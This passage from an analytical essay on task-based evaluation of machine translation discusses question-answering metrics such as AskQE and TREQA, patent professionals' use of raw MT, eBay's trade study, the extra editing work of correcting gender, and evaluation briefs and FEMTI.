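More sentences won't help if the metric and the task weight errors differently. Mohammed and colleagues also had language models play a version of Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and war, while a translation system passed messages between players who used different languages. In 46 cases, "disarmament" became "armament". Games with more of these reversals had more conflicts (a correlation of 0.34), but their translations didn't score lower on COMET (0.08). Some systems added phrases such as "here is the translation" to messages, which correlated with much lower COMET scores (−0.93) but not with more conflicts (0.04). These figures come from only 75 games and can't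 prove that the reversals caused the conflicts, but they suggest that COMET penalised the harmless added phrases and missed the dangerous reversals.

Metrics can also look more reliable than they are when a test includes very bad systems, which any metric will score low. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (Haznitrama and Oh, 2026) compared four metrics with a checklist of what each line of film or television dialogue had to achieve. Within a single system's output, the metrics agreed less with the checklist the better the system was. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 10% to 12% of the translations in a metric's top quarter met no more than 60% of the requirements, while 62% to 70% of those in the bottom quarter met at least 90%. A company that discarded the bottom quarter would therefore lose mostly good translations.

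### Asking questions about a translation

Few organisations can build a flight-booking program or a board game to test their translations. A reading test is simpler, and researchers were already giving people reading tests on machine translations in the 1990s. Writing the questions and marking the answers took too much work for the tests to be used often, but language models can now do both.

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, developed the method behind the question tables that helped English speakers decide whether to share COVID-19 guidance in Spanish. It works like this:

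1. GPT-4o lists the facts in the source text, and another program discards any that the source doesn't support.
2. Llama 3 writes questions based on the source and these facts.
3. Google Translate puts the translation back into the source language.
4. Llama 3 answers each question twice, once from the source and once from the backtranslation.
5. A program compares each pair of answers and averages the results:

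AskQE score = (similarity₁ + similarity₂ + … + similarity_N) / N

Take the instruction "Take 5 mg of warfarin once a day. Call the clinic if you notice unusual bruising." Warfarin is a blood thinner, and an overdose can cause fatal bleeding. Suppose the translation says 50 mg and is otherwise perfect. The answers might look like this, with similarity measured by the words they share:

| Question | Answer from the source | Answer from the backtranslation | Similarity |
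|---|---|---|---|
| Which medicine should you take? | warfarin | warfarin | 1 |
| How much should you take? | 5 mg | 50 mg | 0.5 |
| How often should you take it? | once a day | once a day | 1 |
| When should you call the clinic? | if you notice unusual bruising | if you notice unusual bruising | 1 |

Anyone who reads the table will see the wrong dose, but the average is still 0.875 because the wrong answer gets half a point for "mg". When Ki and colleagues tested AskQE on artificial errors, translations with nothing worse than a spelling mistake averaged 0.815. The translation with the tenfold overdose would score better than a typical one with a harmless typo. A hospital that uses the method should look at the separate answers, or reject any translation that changes the dose, regardless of its average.

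The choice of backtranslation is also open to question. Ki and colleagues argue that a good system is unlikely to hide errors when it translates back. At worst, they say, it will add new errors, which would make the method too cautious. That seems right for numbers, but less so for words with several meanings.

### Results against standard metrics

On biomedical texts with real MT errors, AskQE's scores correlated better with the judgements of professional translators than those of any other method tested (Kendall's tau of 0.265). But translations with a critical error scored only slightly lower on average (0.688) than translations without errors (0.736).

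Ki and colleagues also simulated a user who accepts or rejects translations. They counted a decision as correct if the user accepted a translation with no errors or only minor ones, or rejected a worse one.

| Method | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| AskQE, comparing words in the answers | 75.8% |
| AskQE, rejecting only if more than five answers differ | 74.2% |
| Comparing the whole backtranslation with the source | 68.9% |
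| AskQE, comparing the meaning of the answers | 63.8% |
| xCOMET | 63.8% |
| MetricX | 59.6% |

The second row makes the first row's apparent win over xCOMET and MetricX less impressive. AskQE wrote an average of only 3.4 questions per text, so very few translations can have had more than five different answers. A rule that accepted nearly everything was apparently right 74% of the time because most of the translations were acceptable. To judge the methods, a hospital would need to know how many of the bad translations each one caught. The version of AskQE that agreed best with the professionals also did not make the best decisions.

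*Do LLMs Understand Your Translations?* (Fernandes, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) presents TREQA, a method that uses questions to compare translations of whole paragraphs. TREQA generates questions from the source, a reference translation or both, then answers them from each translation. A trained program rates how well these answers match the correct ones. The tests used translations into English, so they didn't need backtranslation.

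TREQA can also take the competing translations into account when it generates questions. A long paragraph allows so many questions that a random few may miss the errors, but if two translations disagree about who fired a gun, a question writer who has seen both will ask about that. However, the language models tended to copy the "correct" answers from whichever translation came first in the prompt, so TREQA discards these answers and generates new ones from the source or the reference.

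The main test used 180 pairs of translated paragraphs from novels. The table shows how often each method picked the translation that experts preferred. Guessing would pick it 50% of the time.

| Method | With a reference | Without a reference |
|---|---|---|
| TREQA, best version | 65.0% | 57.8% |
| COMET | 62.2% | 46.1% |
| xCOMET | 61.7% | 55.6% |
| GEMBA-MQM, best version | not tested | 55.0% |
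| chrF | 52.2% | not possible |

TREQA's lead over COMET is five pairs out of 180, which could easily be chance, and TREQA also had the advantage of being tried in several versions, with the best one counted, while COMET had only one. On a second collection, where experts had compared human translations of novels with Google's, TREQA did worse than asking Claude Sonnet 3.5 to mark the errors. Sonnet picked the experts' choice in 62% of cases for German, 54% for French and 61% for Russian. TREQA's best results were 52%, 47% and 59%. Questions about the plot probably can't capture much of what makes one translation of a novel better than another. Scoring by questions should work better for discharge instructions, where readers mainly need the facts.

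*OUVIA* (Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues, 2026), a study with people, has more encouraging results. In it, 174 people recorded requests in English, such as questions for a pharmacist, and one of four systems translated them into Portuguese. A Portuguese speaker read the translation and answered up to ten questions about it. A bilingual person marked the answers and rated the translation from 0 to 100. The original speakers saw these results and then rated how satisfied they were, how much they trusted the translation and whether they would use it in real life.

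The share of correct answers correlated with the speakers' ratings at 0.63, compared with 0.56 for the bilingual person's quality score and 0.42 to 0.49 for automatic metrics. Among the best third of translations, the share of correct answers still separated the more usable from the less usable, while the quality score hardly did. This comparison is a little unfair to the quality score, because the researchers had used it to form the thirds.

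The speakers knew no Portuguese, so their ratings depended heavily on the feedback they saw. Being told that a pharmacist got your allergy wrong is much easier to understand than being told that your translation scored 71. The study may therefore partly show which feedback people find convincing. Attanasio and colleagues also chose requests full of names and quantities, which are easy to ask about.

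Their results also differed between groups of speakers, so the overall average would be of little use to a clinic with many Indian patients. White Americans gave an average rating of at least 4 out of 5 to about 66% of their translations, Black Americans to 49%, and native speakers of Hindi to 43%. The bilingual raters also gave lower scores to translations of the Hindi speakers' recordings, so the gap wasn't only due to Hindi speakers rating more strictly.

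### Who chooses the questions

The score depends on which details the questions cover. Despite the 50 mg error, a clerk who files letters by subject still gets the name of the medicine, and a relative who watches for side effects still gets the right warning, but the patient gets ten times the right dose. A test for the patient therefore has to include the dose, which a test for the clerk could leave out.

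AskQE uses a language model to choose the questions, giving it the text but no information about the reader. On COVID-19 texts, roughly 25% of the questions were about amounts and 24% about what something was, but fewer than 3% were about consequences. This reflects what the texts contained, such as case numbers and medical terms. Someone ill at home may care more about what happens if they stop taking a medicine.

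Haznitrama and Oh's checklists do take the situation into account. For each line of dialogue, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote an average of 16 requirements for meaning, intention and social fit, based on who was speaking, to whom and why. All ten systems did best on meaning and worst on social fit. In one example, a character says in Indonesian that we can't change the past. Google's Korean translation is accurate but formal, and it met only two of 23 requirements because it was too cold. A viewer might well find it cold, but 9% seems too low for a correct translation. Gemini also scored the translations and was one of the ten systems, so it would be worth asking Korean speakers to write some of the checklists.

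People can check a model's questions before using them. In *Beyond BLEU* (2026), a paper on sign language translation, a human judge rejected questions that the reference didn't answer or that assumed something the reference didn't state. The judge also tried to answer multiple-choice questions without seeing the text, because a question that can be answered that way tests general knowledge instead of the translation.

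For discharge instructions, a pharmacist and a few former patients could write most of the questions once: which medicine, how much, how often, for how long, and when to come back. The hospital could require correct answers to all of them and let a language model add questions about anything unusual in a particular text. The written questions should also test degree, because AskQE had trouble detecting when a translation made an adjective stronger or weaker. Whether a patient returns to hospital may depend on whether the translation says "pain" or "severe pain".

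Questions written from the source also can't reveal an instruction that appears only in the translation, such as a sentence telling the patient to stop all other medicines. To catch such an addition, the hospital would also have to write questions from the translation and check whether the original answers them.

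## Patent searches, online trade and the cost of correcting gender

A clumsy translation can pass a task-based test, because a stilted sentence can state a dose as correctly as an elegant one. Church and Hovy (1991), in *Good Applications for Crummy Machine Translation*, advised MT developers to make use of this by choosing an application before a measure of quality. Their article appeared in a journal in 1993, when most MT output was poor, but the argument doesn't depend on the output being poor.

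They compared the success rates that another researcher had reported for two systems in 1987. Taum-Meteo, which translated only weather forecasts, had a rate of 80%, and Metal, which translated a much wider range of texts, had one of 45% to 85%. Although these rates overlap, the systems were not equally useful. Meteo handled 80% of its input alone and tried to recognise the rest and send it to a translator. It translated about five million words a year this way, while Metal was still a partial solution to a harder problem.

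### Readers who accept rough translations

From 1963 to 1973, scientists at research centres in Ispra, Italy, and Oak Ridge, Tennessee, read Russian papers in unedited machine translation. In a survey that Church and Hovy cite, they called 21% of the text unintelligible and said it took almost twice as long to read as an English original. Yet 96% had recommended the service to colleagues or would do so, and 87% preferred it to a human translation that took three times as long to arrive. They also asked the developers not to correct "waterfalls", the system's amusing word for "cascades". The respondents were users of the service, so the survey probably missed scientists who had given up on it.

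Translators in a Canadian government trial were much less happy. They had to edit the output of a system called Weidner into finished text, which took about twice as long as translating from scratch, and none of them wanted to continue. In one text, Weidner had put a French article in front of every item in a long list of crop varieties. The translators had to delete each of these articles, even though a reader could have skipped over them.

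Church and Hovy admit that choosing an easy application makes a system look good, and that some people might accuse them of "lying with statistics". They reply that the choice is fair if the application has real value. I find this convincing as advice on what to sell, but less convincing as advice on how to evaluate it, because a developer who picks both the use and the test can leave out the people for whom the system works badly.

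### What patent professionals decide with raw translations

An inventor can't patent something that someone else has already described, in any language. Patent professionals therefore have to search through large numbers of foreign documents, many of them Chinese, Japanese or Korean. Nurminen (2019), in *Decision-making, Risk, and Gist Machine Translation in the Work of Patent Professionals*, interviewed nine of them in Scandinavia. Five worked for companies that file patents, two for a service provider and two for a government patent office. They had 17 years of experience on average, and used raw MT, meaning output that nobody has edited, for some decisions but not others:

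| Decision | Translation they normally rely on |
|---|---|
| Discard a document as irrelevant | Raw MT |
| Monitor someone else's pending application | Raw MT |
| Argue with a patent office about whether an invention is new | Raw MT, unless a document is especially important |
| Launch a product that may infringe a patent | Often a human translation of the relevant documents |
| Go to court over a patent | Human translation |
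| File an application in another language | Human translation |

Patent searchers mostly read machine translations for the gist, the use in which clumsy wording matters least, but their decisions can be serious. One interviewee said that discarding a patent is "a pretty strong decision", because nobody follows it up afterwards. If a mistranslation hid the patent's relevance, the company may find out only when the patent's owner objects to its product.

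Another interviewee called MT successful 90% of the time, because nine out of ten reviews end with the conclusion that the document isn't relevant. That figure measures how often MT leads to a decision, and some of those decisions may be wrong. A closer look can expose a translation error, but only documents that seem relevant get one, so the professionals have little chance of learning how often they discard something important. A patent office or company could find out by having people translate a random sample of the discarded documents.

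### How they limit the risk

The professionals rarely rely on the translated words alone. They look at the drawings and chemical formulas in the original, which need no translation. If a passage makes no sense, they try a second MT system, often the one offered by the patent office of the document's country of origin. Carpuat and colleagues cite several other studies in which seeing two machine translations helped people understand a text. The professionals can also ask a colleague who works closely with the inventors. When they pass a machine translation on to a client, they label it as one, often with the date and the tool's name.

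Some Scandinavian patent professionals could also read a little of the original if it was in German or French. Such partial knowledge is common among users of machine translation. In a survey of one online translation tool's users, described in Nurminen's 2021 dissertation, 83% had some understanding of the language they were translating from. It helps much less with Chinese patents, since few Scandinavian patent professionals read Chinese.

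They order a human translation when a document seems highly relevant, when a decision is borderline or when a mistake would be expensive. None of them described a calculation, but their reasoning amounts to ordering one if:

chance that it prevents a mistake × cost of the mistake > price of the translation

Suppose a human translation costs €500. A company that could lose €1 million in a lawsuit should order the translation if the chance that it will prevent the loss is above 1 in 2,000. If the worst outcome is €1,000 spent on monitoring an irrelevant application, the chance would have to be above 50%. The same reasoning explains why patent searchers discard documents on the basis of MT. A discarded patent could also lead to a lawsuit, but the chance is tiny for any one patent, and one interviewee had "hundreds and hundreds" to go through at a time.

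It can also be sensible to wait before ordering a human translation, because the claims in a pending application, which define what the patent would protect, usually change before the office grants the patent. An early translation may be out of date by the time anyone needs it.

Patent procedure gives people time to correct mistakes. Getting a patent usually takes more than two years, and the office and the applicant write to each other several times. One interviewee described a case in which the examiner had used Google Translate on a Japanese document. The applicant's side used the European Patent Office's tool, got a different wording and pointed out the discrepancy. Neither side could read Japanese, so they couldn't be certain that the second translation was right, but they had noticed the problem.

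Nurminen's study shows how experienced people make raw MT usable, but nine interviews can't establish how often it misleads them. The interviewees also had better English, more training and more time than many MT users. Patent work is therefore weak evidence that raw MT is safe for a recent immigrant who has to understand a letter about their benefits.

### eBay's change of translator

The online marketplace eBay provides evidence on a much larger scale. In 2014 it replaced Bing Translator with its own machine translation system for buyers in several regions. Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu (2018), in *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?*, used the change as a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that lets them compare people it affected with people it didn't.

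They concentrated on American exports to Spanish-speaking Latin America. From May 2014 eBay's new system translated buyers' searches into English to find matching items, and from July it also translated the titles of those items into Spanish. eBay had switched to the new system in Russia in January, but Russia's annexation of Crimea soon led to sanctions, whose effect would have been hard to separate from that of translation.

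The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = change in exports to Latin America − change in exports to other countries

Subtracting the change elsewhere removes influences that all countries share, such as Christmas shopping. But this method could exaggerate the effect if American sellers had limited stock and sold to Mexico what they would otherwise have sold to China. The team therefore made a second comparison, with American exports to the same Latin American countries outside eBay, because eBay is too small to affect those exports much.

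| Compared with | Measure | Increase, 6 months before and after | Increase, 12 months before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| eBay exports to other countries | Number of items | 17.5% | 20.9% |
| eBay exports to other countries | Value in dollars | 13.1% | 17.0% |
| Exports outside eBay to the same countries | Value in dollars | 11.8% | 13.3% |

The working paper's headline figure was the 17.5% increase. The journal version, Brynjolfsson's *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* (2019), puts the increase at 10.9%, which is the safer number to quote. According to MIT News' *When machine learning packs an economic punch*, even this lower figure matches the effect on trade of making the world 26% smaller.

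The improvement in translation looks modest by comparison. eBay had three language experts judge translations of the 500 most common searches, and counted a translation as correct if at least two accepted it. The share of correct translations rose from 84.4% with Bing to 91.4% with the new system. For example, the new system translated *celulares* as "cell phones" instead of Bing's "cellular".

A gain of seven percentage points also means the share of rejected translations fell by almost half, from 15.6% to 8.6%. This drop may be closer to what buyers noticed, since a bad translation can hide the item they want. But eBay could not have predicted from either figure how much more it would sell, because sales also depended on how many people wanted American goods and had failed to find them in Spanish.

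Purchases rose most among inexperienced buyers, by 17.6%, compared with about 11.5% among people who had spent at least $2,500 on eBay in the previous year. The more experienced buyers may have known more English or used other translation tools. The increase was also larger for cheap items and for products such as clothes and antiques, which need more description than a phone with a model number. This pattern makes it more believable that translation caused the increase, because advertising or a stronger economy would be less likely to favor the same buyers and products.

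The study measured the value of better MT, since eBay's customers already had Bing's translations. In MIT News, Brynjolfsson somewhat inaccurately describes the comparison as one between having machine translation and not having it. He also warns against generalising too much from the result, because eBay had to change little else to benefit. eBay supplied the data, and at least one of the three economists disclosed a potentially relevant financial relationship.

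### What a rise in exports leaves out

When exports are the measure, a purchase counts as a success even if the buyer misunderstood the item's title. A system that translated "silver-plated" as "silver" might well increase sales. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report how much people bought, but not how many returned their purchases or got something they didn't want, so their results don't show how buyers fared when a translation was wrong. The overall benefit is probably still real, because the increase was larger over the longer period, which would be surprising if many buyers had felt cheated.

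The gains and losses also fall on different people. Average prices fell slightly, perhaps because American sellers faced more competition, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that buyers gained more than sellers. Shops in Latin America may have lost customers to the United States, a loss that wouldn't appear in export figures. Carpuat and colleagues point to another group missing from such figures, the human translators whose work developers use to train MT systems without paying them.

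### Correcting the same translation for a woman and a man

"I am a friend" is *soy amigo* in Spanish if the speaker is a man and *soy amiga* if she is a woman. The English is the same for both, and MT systems tend to produce the masculine. *What the Harm?* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2024) measured how much extra work this makes for someone who needs the feminine version, for example in a CV or a biography.

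In one study, 88 people corrected Google Translate's output from English into Italian, Spanish or German. Seventy-four were professional translators, and 14 were Italian secondary school students with good English. Each set of texts had 250 sentences. One person corrected each translation to refer to women, and another corrected it to refer to men. Each participant corrected about 15 sentences of each kind and never saw the same one twice. The sentences were equally hard in both versions, so any consistent difference in effort came from gender.

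The team used three kinds of text: sentences from Wikipedia biographies in which the English does not specify gender, similar sentences in which a word like "she" or "himself" shows it, and first-person sentences from TED talks. The times below are totals for 250 sentences.

| Texts and editors | Minutes, feminine | Minutes, masculine | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, gender clear in English | 178 | 131 | 36% |
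| Italian, first-person talks | 153 | 87 | 76% |
| Italian, gender open | 158 | 57 | 178% |
| Spanish, gender open | 133 | 73 | 81% |
| German, gender open | 132 | 30 | 334% |
| Italian, gender open, students | 128 | 29 | 330% |

On average, editors took a little more than twice as long on the feminine versions as on the masculine ones. They made about 12.7 changes per 100 words in the feminine versions and 4.0 in the masculine, a ratio of 3.2, although the paper's introduction gives the ratio as four. They left about three quarters of the sentences in the masculine versions unchanged.

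The students' percentage is almost twice the professionals' for the same kind of Italian text, but in both groups the feminine version took about 100 minutes longer. The professionals also improved other things in both versions, while the students corrected little except gender. The extra time is 24 seconds per sentence, or four minutes for a biography of ten sentences. This is little time for one person's biography, but it adds up for an agency that translates thousands of them.

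The true percentages are probably somewhat lower. The team recorded no time for sentences that editors left unchanged, although someone has to read a sentence to know that it is correct. Most of these sentences were in the masculine versions. If reading one takes five seconds, the average feminine text still takes about 80% longer to check and correct than the masculine one, compared with the recorded 116%.

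Every sentence also mentioned people in a way that requires a choice of gender, so a text such as a washing machine manual, which rarely mentions people, would show hardly any difference. The team tested only one MT system and didn't study gender-neutral language.

### Who pays for the extra work

Savoldi and colleagues calculated what the corrections would cost under two common ways of paying translators. They assumed a full rate of 9 cents a word and used the average results of the professionals who worked on the three Italian sets.

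| Payment for 5,629 words | Feminine | Masculine | Who bears the extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| By number of edits | €202.63 | €177.30 | The customer |
| By number of words | €177.30 | €177.30 | The translator |

Under the first scheme, translators get 35% of the full rate if they change fewer than 10 words in 100, and 40% if they change 10 to 20. The feminine texts needed 10.9 changes per 100 words, just enough to fall in the 40% band. With slightly fewer changes, both versions would have cost the same, so the €25 difference is a poor measure of the extra work. The customer pays 14% more, but the recorded editing time was 78% longer, so even under this scheme the translator isn't fully paid for the extra time.

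A woman who corrects the text herself spends her own time on it. If she doesn't know the target language, she can't correct it, and may send out an Italian CV that refers to her with masculine forms.

### What the metrics registered

Google Translate's output scored between 82 and 85 on COMET for all the sets, which did not indicate a problem. Savoldi and colleagues looked for one by scoring the same output against a feminine and a masculine reference translation. The table shows how much lower the output scored against the feminine reference for the texts that professionals corrected.

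| Texts | Extra editing time | BLEU gap | COMET gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, gender clear in English | 36% | 5% | 1% |
| Italian, first-person talks | 76% | 15% | 2% |
| Spanish, gender open | 81% | 20% | 3% |
| Italian, gender open | 178% | 23% | 4% |
| German, gender open | 334% | 25% | 3% |

COMET scores hardly change, probably because *amigo* and *amiga* mean almost the same thing. Savoldi and colleagues conclude that automatic metrics don't reliably reflect the burden on people. This is clearly true for single sentences, where the correlation between the gap in BLEU and the gap in editing time was only about 0.2.

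For whole sets of texts, however, BLEU ranked all five in the same order as the editing times. Five sets are too few to prove much, but a developer could probably use BLEU with paired references to check whether a new system is less biased than the old one. The developer couldn't use it to estimate how much time or money the corrections would take, because a given drop in BLEU doesn't correspond to a fixed number of minutes or euros. In German, a 25% lower score accompanied more than four times the editing time.

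### Averages and groups of users

In Savoldi and colleagues' experiment, correcting a sentence took an average of 35 seconds for a woman and 16 for a man. Suppose an office translates biographies, 80% of them about men. Its average editing time per sentence is:

0.8 × 16 + 0.2 × 35 = 19.8 seconds

The office then switches to a system that cuts the time for men to 10 seconds but raises it to 45 for women:

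0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 45 = 17 seconds

The average has improved by 14%, but texts about women take 29% longer than before. Measuring time instead of quality doesn't solve this problem, and measuring money wouldn't either, so the office has to report the figures for women and men separately.

Newer studies have found gaps between other groups, such as between Somali- and Spanish-speaking families in Seattle, and between Hindi speakers and white Americans in Attanasio and colleagues' experiment. Carpuat and colleagues also conclude that MT serves people unequally depending on their income and where they live, but they base this on interviews from 2020. Better systems may since have narrowed some of these gaps, or widened them if the improvements were mainly in languages that MT already handled well.

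Gender bias persists in systems newer than the version of Google Translate that Savoldi and colleagues tested. In the 2025 WMT test with product reviews, most systems presented the writer as a man more often than as a woman. Users of a language model can now avoid much of the problem by stating their gender in the instructions, but as Savoldi and colleagues point out, they first have to know that the problem exists. A man who forgets to state his gender will usually get the right endings anyway, but a woman may get masculine ones and, if she doesn't know Italian, learn of the mistake only when an Italian employer asks about it.

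## Translating and judging to a written brief

A woman who tells a translation system her gender before it translates her CV is giving it a very short translation brief. The people who judge such systems usually get no brief, so Liu and colleagues propose giving them one, called an evaluation brief. Carpuat and colleagues include the idea in their case for situated evaluation. It is probably the simplest way to make such evaluation systematic, because it puts the translation's purpose in a document that people can follow, compare and argue about.

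### Who writes the brief and who judges by it

An evaluation brief names at least the audience and the purpose. Liu and colleagues suggest borrowing other items from the translation brief, such as information about the author, the language variety, a style guide and any required terms. Their example is medical information, which may be for health workers or for the public. Unless annotators know which audience it is for, they can't tell whether "myocardial infarction" is the right term or one that will keep readers from understanding the text.

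In a competition such as WMT, the organisers would have to decide what the translations are for and then write the brief. Developers and the translators who produce the references should get a matching brief, because it is unfair to judge their work against requirements they weren't given. Liu and colleagues allow exceptions, such as tests of how well systems handle unusual input. They also want organisers to publish the brief along with the annotators' languages and expertise.

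Annotators who have only a brief to work from must imagine being someone else. Liu and colleagues think a brief is probably not enough unless the annotators also have the right background. Texts for specialists need specialist annotators, and a translation for speakers of several dialects needs annotators who speak more than one of them.

Even with a written brief, the people who depend on a translation usually can't check it against the original, and bilinguals who can check it don't read it as someone who depends on it. An evaluator may therefore need bilinguals to look for errors in meaning and intended readers to say what they understood.

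### One text message, two briefs

Suppose a doctor's practice in Germany sends a patient this message before a blood test:

"Bitte kommen Sie am 3. April um 8 Uhr nüchtern in die Praxis."

It asks the patient to come to the practice at 8 a.m. on 3 April *nüchtern*, which here means without having eaten. (It can also mean sober.) An MT system that knows about the blood test produces this:

"Please come to the practice at 8 a.m. on 3 April. Don't eat breakfast, and drink only water."

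The patient needs the English to prepare for the test. A month later, a lawyer needs it too. The patient had drunk a milky coffee, the practice charged for a second test, and the patient says nobody had mentioned drinks. The evaluation briefs might look like this:

| | For the patient | For the lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Someone with basic English and no medical training | An English-speaking lawyer |
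| Purpose | To arrive on time and properly prepared | To establish what the practice told the patient |
| Medium | A text message, read once on a phone | A document, with the German beside it |
| Style | Everyday words that spell out what to do | Close to the German, with anything vague left vague |
| Background | Patients may drink water before this test but nothing else | The dispute is about whether the message ruled out coffee |
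| Major errors | Anything that could make the patient miss or spoil the test | Anything added, left out or made more precise |
| Judges | People with basic English say what they would do, and a nurse checks their answers | Legal translators compare the two texts |

The translation meets the patient's brief because it explains exactly what the patient has to do. It fails the lawyer's because the German doesn't mention water, and the English could lose the patient the case. "Please come to the practice fasting at 8 a.m. on 3 April" would meet the lawyer's brief by keeping the message as vague as the original, but it would fail the patient's, because the patient might still have the coffee.

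Without a brief, an annotator has to decide whether "drink only water" is a helpful explanation or an unsupported addition, and the answer depends on which of the two readers the translation is for.

### FEMTI and the problem of choosing criteria

Long before language models, researchers tried to derive the evaluation of a translation system from its intended use. ISLE, a European Union project on standards for language technology, produced FEMTI (the Framework for the Evaluation of Machine Translation in ISLE), which builds on an international standard for software quality. Estrella, Popescu-Belis and King, in *The FEMTI guidelines for contextual MT evaluation*, describe it as a website with two long lists. One covers the context of use, including the task, the author, the kind of text and the user. The other covers qualities a system might need, from correct terminology to low cost, with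 metrics for most of them. Evaluators can assess readability, for example, by measuring reading time or asking people to fill in missing words.

A table of weights, about 100 rows by 100 columns, connects the lists. The evaluator selects the contexts that apply, and the program ranks the qualities:

importance of a quality = sum of its weights for all the selected contexts

Estrella and colleagues give two examples from the same organisation:

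| Use | Qualities in the evaluation plan |
|---|---|
| Monitoring large volumes of texts from outside | Terminology, consistency, speed, ease of installation, cost |
| Translating product manuals for customers | Fidelity, consistency, readability, punctuation, reliability, languages covered |

The plan doesn't state how good a system has to be on each quality, and evaluators still have to find the test texts themselves.

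FEMTI's weights had to come from experts, and many were missing. At a tutorial in 2007, four groups planned an evaluation of a system for finding Chinese press articles about the Beijing Olympics. All four agreed that the task was assimilation but disagreed on whether it was searching, extracting information or sorting documents. The 2008 scenario, a real network that monitors news for disease outbreaks, was much more detailed, and the groups' answers overlapped more. This is modest evidence that a detailed brief makes evaluators agree, although the participants had also changed.

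An earlier trial of the lists behind FEMTI had the same problem. In April 2001, five linguists and translators spent three days comparing three MT systems for the European Commission's translators, who would edit the output, and its administrators, who would only read it. Yuste-Rodrigo and Braun-Chen report in *Comparative Evaluation of the Linguistic Output of MT Systems* that choosing the criteria took much of the time and was highly subjective. They later thought they had chosen too many.

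Rating whole texts on seven criteria showed the same trends as simply rating each sentence for accuracy, so the more elaborate criteria again seemed to add little. The Commission's system did best on Commission texts, and the World Health Organization's did best on a text of the kind it was built for. Four short extracts prove little, but the results suggest that choosing the right test texts can matter more than choosing the right criteria.

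FEMTI's uptake seems to have been small. The two tutorials added about 130 links to the table, and another researcher adapted the framework for information retrieval, but there appear to be no published figures on how many organisations used it to choose a system. Estrella, Popescu-Belis and King (2008), in *Improving quality models for MT evaluation based on evaluators' feedback*, call entering the necessary knowledge a complex task. Feedback from the tutorials was that users still needed experience in MT evaluation, which is a serious drawback in a tool for people who want to buy a system. They need less expertise to write a brief in ordinary language. A nurse, for example, can describe patients without knowing what a cloze test is.

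### Translating with and without instructions

An evaluation brief is also more useful now than in FEMTI's day because the translation system can take it as input. Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026), in *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, tested how much this helps in more than 50 languages. They mainly used Gemma, a family of open language models from Google, to translate English texts with and without a short instruction about the audience, tone and purpose.

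A model with 27 billion parameters translated "I am glad that you agree" into a stiff French sentence with the formal *vous*. When an instruction asked for a casual, sarcastic message between female friends, the same model wrote "Ah, super que tu sois d'accord, finalement", which uses the informal *tu* and sounds sarcastic.

Another Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, gave each translation an ESA score for meaning and a score for fit to the instruction, which Merx and colleagues call adaptedness. Both scores ranged from 0 to 100. Gemini always received the instruction, even when the translating model hadn't. In the five languages the team studied most closely, instructions raised average adaptedness by 9 to 11 points for models with at least 12 billion parameters, but raised scores for meaning by only 2 to 4 points.

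It is hardly surprising that a system does better when it knows what the judge will look for. The differences between kinds of text are more informative. The table shows the change in fit for the 27-billion-parameter model on texts from WMT 2024:

| Kind of text | French | Indonesian | Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | +21.0 | +26.1 | +19.9 |
| Speech | +12.4 | +16.2 | +11.6 |
| Literature | +7.7 | +12.0 | +8.0 |
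| News | −1.1 | +2.2 | −0.2 |

On a second collection, the model gained 16.5 points for conversations and 14.8 for social media comments, but only 4.0 for miscellaneous web texts and 2.5 for how-to instructions. This is probably because models write in a fairly formal style by default, which already suits news and manuals. Gemini judged mainly tone and context, and nobody tested whether readers could follow the instructions, so a hospital's discharge instructions may still need a brief despite the small gain for how-to texts.

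The models often produced the right style from a description of the situation. When Merx and colleagues explicitly asked for formal or informal language, the 27-billion-parameter model used the requested style in 95.0% of the cases they could score, across eight languages. When they described only the speakers and the setting, it used the intended style in 93.1%. Such descriptions are closer to a real translation brief than WMT's 2026 instructions, which state the required style directly.

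The 93.1% comes from a second attempt, after the team replaced a situation involving strangers in an online forum. They had expected formal language there, but the model used it in 89.8% of the Hindi cases and only 7.4% of the German ones. Germans often address strangers online informally, so the model's informal German was arguably closer to the custom than the test's expectation was. The same brief can call for different styles in different languages, so an annotator has to know the local customs as well as the language.

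### When the brief makes things worse

The smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, failed much more often when given instructions. When translating into Javanese, it failed completely in 7.0% of cases without instructions and 45.5% with them, usually by writing in another language such as Indonesian. Sometimes it answered a question instead of translating it. For Ukrainian, the failure rate rose from 2.6% to 16.5%.

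Instructions also hurt translations in widely spoken languages, lowering the small model's average score for meaning in French by 57.6 points on the WMT texts. An aid worker who runs a small model offline on a phone should therefore test it with and without a brief. Developers can largely fix the problem with extra training on the larger model's translations, which cut the failure rate to 4.0% in Javanese and zero in Ukrainian.

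Relying on standard metrics would have led to the wrong conclusion about both models. For the 27-billion-parameter model, instructions lowered the xCOMET and chrF scores in all five languages, although Gemini rated the translations as better. In 21% to 50% of cases with informal texts, Gemini rated the translation with instructions higher while xCOMET rated the one without higher. One reason may be that the reference translations were rather formal. For the small model's Javanese output, the xCOMET score rose from 0.625 to 0.707 even though nearly half of the translations failed, probably because the metric didn't detect that they were in Indonesian.

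### How far generic scores are enough

Merx and colleagues also had people rate translations to check whether fit and meaning are different. One native speaker of each of the five languages scored 160 translations on both. The scores had a correlation of 0.86, which looks like a strong argument against the extra work of judging fit. Squaring the correlation shows that one score accounts for about 74% of the variation in the other.

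I think this is good evidence that a generic score is often sufficient. A translation that gets the meaning wrong is rarely useful for any purpose, so a buyer can safely use a general ranking to rule out bad systems. For news, where instructions made almost no difference, the buyer may not need to do much more.

There were again some large exceptions to the average. The two scores differed by more than 20 points for 12% of all translations and 21.4% of those from conversations. One Khmer translation got 100 for meaning and 50 for fit, with the comment "Perfect translation, but the tone is too harsh". A company that checked its translated customer chats only for meaning could give such a message a perfect score and send it to customers.

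The correlation is also probably higher than it would be for a truly generic score. The same person gave both scores on the same screen, so one score could easily influence the other. More importantly, the raters could see the instruction while they scored the meaning, which WMT's annotators in 2024 and 2025 could not.

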